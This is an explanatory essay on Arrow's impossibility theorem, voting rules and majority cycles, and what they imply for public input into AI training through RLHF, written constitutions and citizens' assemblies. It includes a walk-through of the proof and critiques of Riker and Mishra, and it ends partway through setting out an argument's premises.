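# Arrow's impossibility theorem and democratic input to AI systems

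## Voting rules, majority cycles and the places where the public can influence an AI system

Arrow's impossibility theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' opinions into collective decisions. It shows that when members each rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings into a single group ranking can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have argued ever since about what this means for democracy. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because companies train AI systems partly on people's judgments about how the systems should behave, and people disagree. Any democratic process for settling these disagreements needs a way to combine people's views. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate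 control* (Daly, 2026) points out that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has itself called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI.

### Rankings and head-to-head votes

Social choice theorists call the options in a collective choice "alternatives". These can be candidates for office, tax policies, lines in a rulebook or answers that a chatbot might give. A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst, and ABC is shorthand for A first, B second and C last. Rankings are transitive, so somebody who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A profile lists every participant's ranking. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns what individuals report into a collective result, which may be a single winner or a complete ranking.

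A group choosing between two alternatives can simply pick the one that more people prefer. With three or more, it is no longer obvious what "more people prefer" means. One natural idea is to hold a majority vote between every pair. An alternative that beats each of the others is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who studied these contests in the 1780s. It has a strong claim to be the group's choice because no other alternative can win a majority against it.

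Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three people whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B by two votes to one, because the people with rankings ABC and CAB prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, with votes from ABC and BCA, and C beats A with votes from BCA and CAB. This pattern is called a majority cycle. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majorities conflict because each consists of a different pair of people.

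A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose a chair puts two of the alternatives to a vote and then matches the winner against the third. Whichever alternative enters last will win. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A.

### One profile, several winners

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example with 23 participants. Here, let the participants be evaluators and A, B and C be a model's three responses to the same question.

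| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Head to head, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is another cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Plurality, the rule in most everyday elections, counts only first places. B has nine, A has eight and C has six, so B wins. Most other rules also use some of what the evaluators reported below their top choice.

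The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, scores an alternative by how many others each participant ranks below it. With three alternatives, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. C gets 12 points from its six first places and 13 from its second places, or 25 in total. B gets 18 plus 6, or 24, and A gets 16 plus 4, or 20. The collective ranking is therefore C, B, A. C comes first despite having the fewest first places, because only four people put it last.

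Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places whenever none has more than half, and moves its supporters' votes to their next choice. C drops out first. Four of its six supporters prefer A and two prefer B, so A overtakes B and wins by 12 to 11. The ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of Borda's.

Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results one at a time, from the widest margin to the narrowest, and discards any result that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it first accepts C's seven-vote victory over A, then B's three-vote victory over C, which together give the order B, C, A. It discards A's one-vote victory over B because that result contradicts this order.

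Three respectable rules have thus produced three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Each winner would also lose a head-to-head majority vote against one of the others. Fifteen evaluators prefer C to A, thirteen prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to B.

Much of the disagreement between the voting rules in this example, though, depends on how one evaluator ranked second and third place. If one of the four people who ranked CAB had ranked CBA instead, B would have beaten A by 12 to 11 and become the Condorcet winner. B would also have won under instant runoff and tied with C under Borda.

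Voting rules can disagree even when majorities do not cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which C is the Condorcet winner. A wins under plurality with eight first places, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. B wins under Borda, by 44 points to C's 38. B loses to C by one vote but beats the fourth candidate, D, by 21 to 0, while C beats D by only 14 to 7. Condorcet's approach counts how many contests a candidate wins, while Borda's also counts the margins. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet and Borda disagreed over whether margins should count, and both views still have serious defenders.

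### Where the public can come in

Before any of these rules can be applied, somebody must decide what the alternatives are and who can vote, and neither is obvious for AI systems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) follow a system's development from the decision to build it, through data collection and labelling, to adjustments after release. They see room for collective input at every stage, and observe that a small number of people currently make most of the consequential choices.

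Developers already collect human input on a large scale by asking people to compare outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward the outputs that people preferred. Developers start with a language model that can continue a piece of text, and fine-tune it on good examples of questions and answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that they usually go further because good examples are expensive, and qualities such as politeness or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators choose between two or more answers to a question. In one example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which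 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

Developers then use these choices to build a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score predicting human approval. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

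If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will choose A in about 73 percent of comparisons, and if A leads by two points, in about 88 percent. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

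In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, training could exploit mistakes in the reward model, raising the scores but not improving the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies usually run this sequence more than once and keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

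The alternatives in RLHF are a handful of responses to one prompt, and the voters are the annotators. According to Conitzer and colleagues, developers have typically recruited annotators through crowdwork and contracting firms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, so they are hardly "the public" in the way an electorate is. Unlike the 23 evaluators, they also don't vote together. In a simple version of the process, one person judges the responses to each prompt, and the reward model merges the judgments of many people about many prompts, which in effect applies a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one.

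*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, which further limits what annotators can influence. RLHF mostly shapes style and other subtle preferences, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a computer can check. Developers can also replace some human comparisons with judgments from another AI model.

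The public can also influence an AI system through written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model revises its own draft answers in light of them. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of responses, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. Here the alternatives are candidate principles, or whole sets of them, and the voters are whoever contributes to the text, which can vary a great deal. Anthropic (2023) drew on public input to produce a constitution of 75 principles, one of which favors the response that is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as authors five named people, several of Anthropic's Claude models and "many other contributors", and thanks Anthropic colleagues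 and external reviewers.

Sets of principles are hard to vote on. Ten proposed principles, each of which the group can accept or reject, make 1,024 possible constitutions, too many for people to rank. The group can instead vote on each principle separately, but the result may be a set that no voter wanted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 13 people vote on three proposals. None of them wants all three rejected, yet each proposal fails by seven votes to six.

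An institution can also put rules of conduct for an AI system to a panel or a vote without changing the model's training. A university might ask whether students may use a chatbot for coursework freely, only if they disclose it, or never. The alternatives are a few draft rules in ordinary language, and the voters are the institution's members or a panel representing them. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* reports on six universities that let students help make the rules on AI. Sometimes the participants are organizations with very different stakes. Bachmann and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps secondary school students find degree programs. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants a prominent place in its answers. It is far from clear that all these groups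 deserve equal votes.

Finally, the public can influence which systems companies build, and how fast. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Daly wants local residents to have a say over proposed data centers. At this level, the alternatives are policies, and the voters are citizens, residents or members of an assembly.

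A majority cycle cannot arise if the only question is whether to build something, because there are just two alternatives. But policy questions often acquire a third option, such as building on certain conditions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could decide in advance what standards a finished system must meet, for example how much bias a tool for filtering job applications may show. Opinion polls tend to leave such choices open. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of the voters said that AI is moving too fast. We cannot tell from that figure alone whether they would choose a pause, a licensing system or something else, or whether any of these would beat all the others head to head.

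A developer with the 23 evaluators' ballots could use the Borda count to claim that people want response C. A critic could argue for A or B from the same ballots by using other rules. Arrow's theorem limits every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, including any cleverer rule that someone might yet invent. If reasonable rules disagree about the same people, it is unclear in what sense "what the public wants" can guide an AI.

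## Arrow's five conditions and the proof that they conflict

Arrow began with properties that a good voting rule ought to have and asked which rules have all of them, whereas Condorcet and Borda each began with a particular rule and studied how it behaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's approach was new, and he developed it while still a graduate student.

Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* introduced the problem with a community of three voters who must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. They will face the choice repeatedly, and some options may not always be available. Arrow thought that a rational community would rank all three once, then each time choose the highest-ranked option available. So he looked for a rule that produces a whole ranking, not just a winner. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values*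 followed in 1951, and its second edition restated the conditions in 1963. They are given below in the form that has since become standard.

### Rankings in, a ranking out

Arrow's framework starts with a finite group of people, numbered 1 to $n$, and a set $X$ of alternatives. Each person $i$ has a ranking $R_i$, and $x R_i y$ means that $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. The ranking is complete, meaning that $i$ can compare any two alternatives. It is also transitive, and it may contain ties. Economists call such a ranking a weak ordering. The notation $x P_i y$ means that $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$.

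A social welfare function $f$ turns each profile into a collective relation $R$:

$$R = f(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n)$$

Here $x R y$ means the group ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $x P y$ means it ranks $x$ strictly higher. The function receives no information about how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another. Arrow left this out because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

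Somebody has to choose $f$ before knowing what people prefer, so $f$ has to cover every set of preferences they might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents aggregation rules as tables, with one row for each possible profile and the collective result in the last column. Two sets of instructions that always give the same results count as the same rule, even if they are worded differently.

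These tables are large. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings: six without ties, three with two alternatives tied for first place, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. Three people can each hold any of the 13, so their table has $13^3 = 2{,}197$ rows, one for each profile. For the 23 evaluators who ranked three model responses, the table would have about $4 \times 10^{25}$ rows. With three people, there are $13^{2197}$ ways to fill the last column with weak orderings, a number with 2,448 digits. Arrow's theorem implies that each of those tables breaks at least one of his conditions.

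### The five conditions

Unrestricted domain is the condition that the rule must work for every possible profile. If $\mathcal{W}(X)$ stands for the set of all weak orderings of $X$, then $f$ must give a result for every list in

$$\mathcal{W}(X)^n$$

The Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, but a rule that declares no result when pairwise majority votes fail to produce a ranking does not. Arrow imposed the condition because we usually choose a rule before we know people's tastes, so it has to work for whatever tastes they turn out to have. He accepted that we sometimes do know something about those tastes. If people care only about their own consumption, for instance, the rule need not handle profiles in which they care about something else. The condition covers the variety of preferences among a fixed set of alternatives and does not require one rule to handle every possible set of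 alternatives.

Social ordering is the condition that the collective result is always a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed. For all $x$, $y$ and $z$ in $X$:

$$x R y \text{ or } y R x; \qquad \text{if } x R y \text{ and } y R z, \text{ then } x R z$$

The Borda count meets this too, because numerical scores can always be put in order. Pairwise majority voting breaks it whenever there is a majority cycle, as with the 23 evaluators. A rule can also fail by leaving pairs unranked. A rule that ranks $x$ above $y$ only when everybody does will never produce a cycle, but it cannot compare most pairs on which people disagree. Arrow at first defended social ordering as part of what it means for a group to choose rationally. After the economist James Buchanan objected that groups need not behave like rational individuals, Arrow argued in 1963 that transitivity keeps the final choice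 from depending on the path taken to it. He wanted to exclude cases such as a chair picking the winner by arranging the order of votes.

Weak Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the rule to respect unanimous strict preferences:

$$\text{if } x P_i y \text{ for every person } i, \text{ then } x P y$$

Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count meet this condition. Plurality does not if we use it to rank all the alternatives. If all 23 evaluators had reported ABC, B and C would tie with no first places, although everyone prefers B to C. A ranking that stays the same whatever people report is a more drastic violation. Arrow had in mind societies governed by convention, such as a religious code. He thought nobody could dispute the condition except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

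Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short, is the condition that the collective comparison of two alternatives depends on individual preferences between those two only. Take any two profiles, $\langle R_i \rangle$ and $\langle R_i^* \rangle$, with collective results $R$ and $R^*$, and let $R|_{\{x,y\}}$ stand for the part of a ranking that concerns just $x$ and $y$. Then:

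$$\text{if } R_i|_{\{x,y\}} = R_i^*|_{\{x,y\}} \text{ for every person } i, \text{ then } R|_{\{x,y\}} = R^*|_{\{x,y\}}$$

Pairwise majority voting meets this condition because it ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two options. The Borda count violates it. Among the 23 evaluators, C beats B by 25 points to 24. If two of the four people who reported CAB change to CBA, they still prefer C to B, so nobody has changed their mind about B and C. But B gains a point on each of those two ballots by overtaking A, and now beats C by 26 to 25.

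Independence has caused the most controversy of the five conditions. Arrow motivated it with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filled in their ballots. He argued that the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and count only the remaining candidates. In his example, a Borda-style rule awards four, three, two and one points. Two voters rank the candidates $x, y, z, w$ and a third ranks them $z, w, x, y$, so $x$ wins with ten points to eight for $z$. If $y$ dies and the officials count again with three, two and one points, $x$ and $z$ tie on seven, even though every voter ranked $y$ below $x$. The example does not quite match the condition, because a death changes which candidates are available, whereas independence compares two sets of preferences over the same candidates.

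Non-dictatorship is the condition that no single person's strict preferences always become the collective ones. In symbols, there is no person $d$ such that, for every profile in the domain and all $x$ and $y$,

$$x P_d y \text{ implies } x P y$$

A rule that copies person 1's ranking violates the non-dictatorship condition, while pairwise majority voting satisfies it. Arrow wanted collective methods of choice, and dictatorship is not one. But the condition is much weaker than a requirement of equality. A rule that gave one evaluator 20 votes and the other 22 evaluators one vote each would satisfy it, because the 22 could still outvote the one if they all agreed.

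Any four of the five conditions are compatible. With three or more people and three or more alternatives, each of these rules breaks exactly one:

| Rule | The condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority voting, used only when it yields a ranking | Unrestricted domain |
| Pairwise majority voting | Social ordering |
| A fixed ranking, whatever people report | Weak Pareto |
| Borda count | Independence |
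| Copying person 1's ranking | Non-dictatorship |

Arrow wrote that the conditions "are of course value judgments and could be called into question", so someone can reject one of them without making a mathematical mistake.

In his original list, Arrow built social ordering into the definition of a social welfare function and used two conditions, positive association and citizens' sovereignty, instead of weak Pareto. Under positive association, if an alternative moves up in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, it must not lose any collective comparison it won before. Citizens' sovereignty forbids the rule from fixing the comparison of any two alternatives in advance.

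Together with independence, positive association and citizens' sovereignty imply weak Pareto. Citizens' sovereignty guarantees at least one profile in which the group ranks $x$ above $y$. If $x$ is moved to the top of everyone's ranking in that profile, the group still ranks $x$ above $y$ by positive association. By independence, it must do so in every other profile in which everyone prefers $x$ to $y$. The 1963 edition assumed weak Pareto directly, which simplified the proof, and addressed a flaw that Julian Blau had pointed out in the first version.

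### The proof

The proof assumes that a rule meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence. It then tracks which groups of people can force a result, and shows that the rule must have a dictator.

A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A strictly above B whenever all the group's members strictly prefer A to B, whatever everyone else prefers. A group prevails on A over B if the collective ranking puts A strictly above B whenever all its members strictly prefer A to B and everyone else strictly prefers B to A. A group that is decisive for A over B therefore also prevails on A over B. Under independence, a single profile is enough to show that a group prevails, because the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two options. If A is ranked above B in one profile where the group prefers A and everyone else prefers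 B, it must be ranked above B in every profile where people divide in that way.

#### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose that a group G prevails on A over B, and let C be any third alternative. The first claim is that G is decisive for A over C. Take any profile in which all of G prefer A to C. The others may think what they like about A and C. Now construct a new profile that keeps everyone's view of A and C but moves B:

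| People | Ranking in the constructed profile |
|---|---|
| Members of G | A, then B, then C |
| Everyone else | B on top, with A and C below it as before |

Any further alternatives go at the bottom of everyone's ranking. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule produces a collective ranking for this profile. The members of G prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, so A comes above B in the collective ranking, because G prevails on that pair. Everyone prefers B to C, so B comes above C by weak Pareto. Social ordering makes the collective ranking transitive, so A comes above C. Each person ranks A and C in the same order in this profile as in the original one, so by independence A also comes above C in the original collective ranking.

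A similar construction replaces A, the upper alternative in the pair, with C. Let the members of G rank C, then A, then B, and let everyone else put A below both B and C, ranking those two however they like. The collective ranking must put C above A because everyone does, and A above B because G prevails on that pair, so it must put C above B. By independence, G is decisive for C over B.

Alternating the two moves takes G through all six ordered pairs. Starting from A over B, G gains A over C (by replacing the lower alternative), then B over C (by replacing the upper one), B over A, C over A, C over B, and finally A over B again, this time regardless of what others think. Arrow's 1950 proof for two people follows the same sequence. With more than three alternatives, the same moves reach every other pair. For example, replacing B with E and then A with D takes G from A over B to D over E.

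So a group that can force one result on one pair against united opposition can force any result on any pair. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) calls this step the contagion lemma. A group with this power is called decisive. A society might want experts to settle one question and residents another, but a rule that meets these four conditions cannot give a group the power to override everyone else on only some pairs.

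#### A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one

Let G now be any decisive group with at least two members. Split it into two parts, G1 and G2, each with at least one member. Everybody outside G, if there is anyone, forms a third group. Give the three groups the rankings from Condorcet's cycle:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | A, B, C |
| G2 | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

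Unrestricted domain again guarantees a collective ranking. Everyone in G prefers B to C, and G is decisive, so the collective ranking puts B above C. The ranking is also complete, so either A ranks at least as high as B, or B ranks strictly above A.

If A comes at least as high as B, then A comes strictly above C by transitivity. But only G1 prefers A to C, and everyone else prefers C to A. By independence, society ranks A above C whenever G1 does and everyone else disagrees. Since such power over one pair extends to every pair, G1 is decisive.

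If the rule ranks B strictly above A, then G2 prevails on B over A, because only its members prefer B to A. By the same reasoning, G2 is decisive. So whichever way the rule ranks A and B, one part of G is decisive on its own.

#### The shrinking ends at one person

Weak Pareto makes the group of all $n$ people decisive. We can split any decisive group of at least two people to find a smaller decisive group inside it, then repeat with the smaller group. Each round removes at least one person, so after at most $n-1$ rounds (22 for the evaluators) a single person remains. This person is decisive for every pair, which is what Arrow means by a dictator. The rule therefore breaks non-dictatorship, so no rule can meet all five conditions.

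#### Where familiar rules leave the argument

The shrinking step fails for pairwise majority voting, which has no dictator, because the rule violates social ordering. Under this rule, any two people in a group of three are decisive. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and let G be persons 1 and 2. Majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so a transitive collective ranking would have to put A above C, and person 1 would have prevailed alone. But a majority also prefers C to A, so the majorities form a cycle and person 1 gains no special power.

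The Borda count fails at a different step of the proof, the one that uses independence. Suppose G is all three people, person 1 ranks ABC, and persons 2 and 3 rank BCA. B beats A by five points to two. Independence would then imply that B beats A whenever persons 2 and 3 prefer B and person 1 prefers A. But if person 1 reports ACB and the other two report BAC, A and B tie on four points, even though each person ranks A and B in the same order as before.

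Grossi proves the theorem, for rankings without ties, by considering the collection of all decisive groups. If a rule meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence, then everyone together is decisive, a group is decisive exactly when the people outside it are not, and the members shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties an ultrafilter, and use it to make precise the idea of a "large" set. Among finitely many people, an ultrafilter always includes a group of one, and that person is a dictator. Majorities are "large" in the ordinary sense, but the members shared by two majorities may not form a majority. Among three people, persons 1 and 2 are a majority, as are persons 1 and 3, but the two groups share only person 1.

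### Why two alternatives escape

Both main steps of the proof rely on moving a third alternative within the constructed profiles. With only two alternatives, these steps are impossible, Condorcet's cycle cannot arise, and majority voting meets all five conditions. Independence holds automatically because there are no other alternatives that could affect the ranking.

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that meets another attractive set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four. The rule must work for every profile. It must be anonymous, so swapping two participants' ballots never changes the result. It must be neutral, so if everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too. Finally, it must be positively responsive, meaning that if an alternative is winning or tied, and some voters switch to it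 while nobody switches away, it must win outright.

Of the 23 evaluators, 12 prefer A to B and 11 prefer B to A. Suppose that a rule meets May's conditions but does not choose A, so the result is B or a tie. Now let one of A's supporters switch to B, which makes it 11 for A and 12 for B. A and B have swapped vote totals, so anonymity and neutrality require the result to swap too. A must win if B won before, and the result must still be a tie if it was a tie before. But B was winning or tied and has just gained a vote, so positive responsiveness requires B to win outright. These requirements contradict each other, so the rule must have chosen A originally. The same reasoning works for any other majority. If the votes are equal, anonymity and neutrality alone force a tie.

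Other rules for two alternatives each break at least one condition. Unequal voting weights break anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the status quo breaks neutrality. Favoring one alternative in this way may be justified, as when a jury presumes innocence. Requiring two thirds for either alternative to win breaks positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often won't break a tie.

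May's theorem also shows how few options remain when there are three or more alternatives. Independence requires a rule to settle each pair separately, and majority voting is the only rule for a single pair that has all of May's properties. But separate majority decisions can form a cycle. Treating people or alternatives unequally does not solve the problem unless it goes as far as making one person a dictator, because Arrow's proof assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality.

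### What "dictator" means

Arrow calls a person a dictator if the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever that person does. A dictator need not give orders, and other people may still have some influence. For example, a rule could follow person 1's ranking and use person 2's to break any ties in it. Person 1 would still be a dictator, because person 2's ranking matters only where person 1 is indifferent.

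Arrow's definition of a dictator can include someone who would not ordinarily be called one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a character from a Woody Allen film who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is nearest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority voting. Whenever he strictly prefers one option to another, so does the member nearest him, and their two votes form a majority. His strict preferences therefore always become the committee's, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only follows others and the vote is as fair as any majority vote can be.

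The example depends on a restricted domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* counts 338 possible cases for the committee when there are three options: 13 rankings for each of the other two members, and two possible neighbours for Zelig. In none of these cases is Zelig on one side and both of the others on the opposite side. Unrestricted domain includes such cases. If the dictator at the end of Arrow's proof prefers A to B and everybody else prefers B to A, the collective ranking still ranks A above B, which is much closer to what most people would call undemocratic.

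We cannot identify a dictator of this kind from a single vote. An evaluator whose ballot matches the final ranking exactly may just have been on the winning side of every comparison. To find out whether the rule has a dictator, we would have to know what rankings it would produce from other ballots.

### What the theorem asserts

Arrow's theorem is that, if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no social welfare function meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. Each condition covers every profile in the domain, so a single violation is enough for a rule to fail. The theorem does not imply that violations happen often. Arrow himself pointed out that the voting paradox need not occur, and that he had shown only that some preferences would produce it.

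The theorem also does not imply that real elections have hidden dictators. A rule that meets the other four conditions must have a dictator, but the usual voting rules each break at least one of them. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count break independence, and pairwise majority voting breaks social ordering.

A breach of independence also differs from a majority cycle in that it can't be seen in a single set of ballots. The Borda count's ranking of the three model responses, C, B, A, is complete and transitive. The breach appears only when we compare that ranking with the one the rule would have produced if two evaluators had changed their minds about A and B. Critics of Arrow have asked why results for different sets of preferences should have to be consistent with one another in this way. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we may expect a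 new collective ranking, but it need not bear any particular relation to the old one.

Arrow's framework assumes a fixed group of people and a fixed list of alternatives, whereas most real procedures are reused with new voters and new options. The theorem still applies to these procedures, because if no rule can meet the conditions for one fixed group and list, no rule can meet them for every group and list.

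The proof also doesn't depend on the rankings being preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have applied the theorem to scientists comparing theories by several criteria, and to a single person combining several rankings of the same options. How much the theorem matters in these cases also depends on whether Arrow's conditions are plausible for the problem. In the best-known political interpretation, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible.

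## The argument from Arrow's theorem against public input

Riker made his case in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), where he used "populism" to mean the claims that public policy ought to be what the people as a body want and that people are free when their wishes are law. He thought Arrow's theorem showed that "what the people want" often refers to nothing. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes his verdict that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie described the view that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible" as the main intellectual trend in American political science, and traced it to Arrow and Riker.

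If Riker was right, an AI company that asks what the public wants is asking a question with no answer.

### Riker and his critics

*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) separates two arguments in Riker's book. One is that different voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots, so the rule determines the result as much as the voters do, and we have no independent measure of the popular will to check the rules against. Riker therefore called election results arbitrary, by which he meant that they need not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random or unpredictable. With the 23 evaluators, for example, the winning response depends on whether the developer uses plurality, instant runoff or the Borda count.

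A populist could reply that a group can adopt a reasonable rule in advance and treat the result as the popular will. Riker's other argument was meant to answer this reply. He argued that people sometimes vote strategically and whoever sets the agenda can sometimes steer the outcome, so we can't tell from a result what the voters sincerely wanted.

Riker still wanted elections. He defended a view he called liberalism, under which voting only has to let citizens remove officials they dislike. On this view democracy is "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He opposed giving citizens a more direct role, and worried about future schemes in which they would listen to debates and vote on laws by push button. An online vote on a chatbot's rules would closely resemble such a scheme.

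Mackie replied mostly by going through Riker's historical examples of agenda manipulation. He argued that in each case either the manipulation never happened or the evidence for it is very weak. He also argued that even if we sometimes can't tell whether a vote was honest, it doesn't follow that we never can. And he pointed out that a politician who manipulates an agenda must already have a good idea of what the voters prefer, which counts against the claim that nobody can know it.

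Dowding accepts much of this but thinks that Riker's main point holds even for the Borda count, which Mackie defends. In Dowding's example, five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians rank the drinks for a reception where the caterer will serve only one. When the list has beer and five soft drinks, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25 under the Borda count. The organizer then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks these just below beer, and the theologians rank them last. Now beer beats coffee by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about either. We may still feel that the theologians should get their coffee, but Dowding argues that this is because their objection to alcohol deserves special weight, not because the Borda count has revealed a general will that favors them. A company that decides which principles go on a ballot has the same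 power as the organizer to change the result.

### How the argument reached AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses an AI system that would continually collect people's ethical preferences and combine them into decisions. He says the obstacles include impossibility theorems and the fact that individuals' own preferences are often inconsistent. He then considers having people discuss and vote on the principles that an AI system should follow. This could make the principles legitimate, because people would have actively endorsed them. Gabriel admits that the paradoxes may return when people choose how to vote, "raising the prospect of regress". He treats this as a difficulty in designing democratic procedures and does not conclude that we should do without them.

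Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The alternatives are a model's possible outputs, and the voters are the people who compare them. Mishra assumes that these people represent the model's users, but argues that even so, there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model in a way that respects democratic norms.

Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model for outsiders. Companies whose evaluators have the same preferences may still build different models if they combine the preferences differently, and an outside auditor would struggle to compare them. He thinks it would be better still for all developers to agree on one rule, but concedes that it isn't obvious how. He also recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of trying to align a single model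 with everybody. This second recommendation comes mainly from a different impossibility theorem, Amartya Sen's result about individual rights.

The case for disclosure is strong. If three reasonable rules can choose three different responses from the same ballots, a company that says only "we asked 23 people" hasn't fully explained how it reached its answer. Arrow's theorem gives much less support to the advice about narrower groups. It applies whenever two or more people choose among three or more alternatives, whether the model is built for schoolteachers or for the whole world. A narrower group helps only if its members think alike enough to avoid the preference profiles that cause problems.

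Mishra also describes respect for democratic norms as treating everyone who gives feedback equally. That property is anonymity, which is not among Arrow's conditions. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all have it, but they fail Arrow's independence condition. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions also doesn't state unrestricted domain, so readers can easily miss that relaxing it is one way to avoid the impossibility.

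His numerical example needs a correction too. With the outputs relabelled A, B and C, the rankings are:

| Share of evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | ABC |
| 45% | BCA |
| 25% | CAB |

Mishra appears to have reversed two results, reporting that plurality selects A and that a majority rule based on ranked choices selects B. B wins under plurality because it has the most first places, with 45 percent. If the majority rule is a runoff, C drops out and all of its supporters prefer A to B, so A wins by 55 to 45. If the rule is a series of head-to-head votes, no option wins because the profile contains a majority cycle, in which A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

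Once the two winners are swapped, the example does show that reasonable rules can disagree, as Mishra intends, but the disagreement is fairly mild. For every hundred evaluators, B gets 120 points under the Borda count, C gets 95 and A gets 85. B also wins under ranked pairs, which discards A's victory over B because it has the narrowest margin. A developer would have a better case for B here than for any of the three responses in the 23-evaluator example, though both profiles contain a cycle.

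### The strong version of the argument

Neither Gabriel nor Mishra concludes that developers should stop asking the public, though people can easily take the theorem as a reason to stop. In the student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy interprets Mishra as suggesting that AI cannot be aligned with society as a whole, because no method can produce a full set of rational social preferences. Reddy also reports that Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit accept the theorem but think AI can still be partly aligned with society, on matters of broad consensus.

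To rule out public input altogether, someone would need an argument like this:

1. Public input can guide an AI system only if it yields a collective ranking of the alternatives.
2. That ranking must come from people's individual rankings alone.
3. The ranking is legitimate only if the rule that produces it meets all five of Arrow's conditions.
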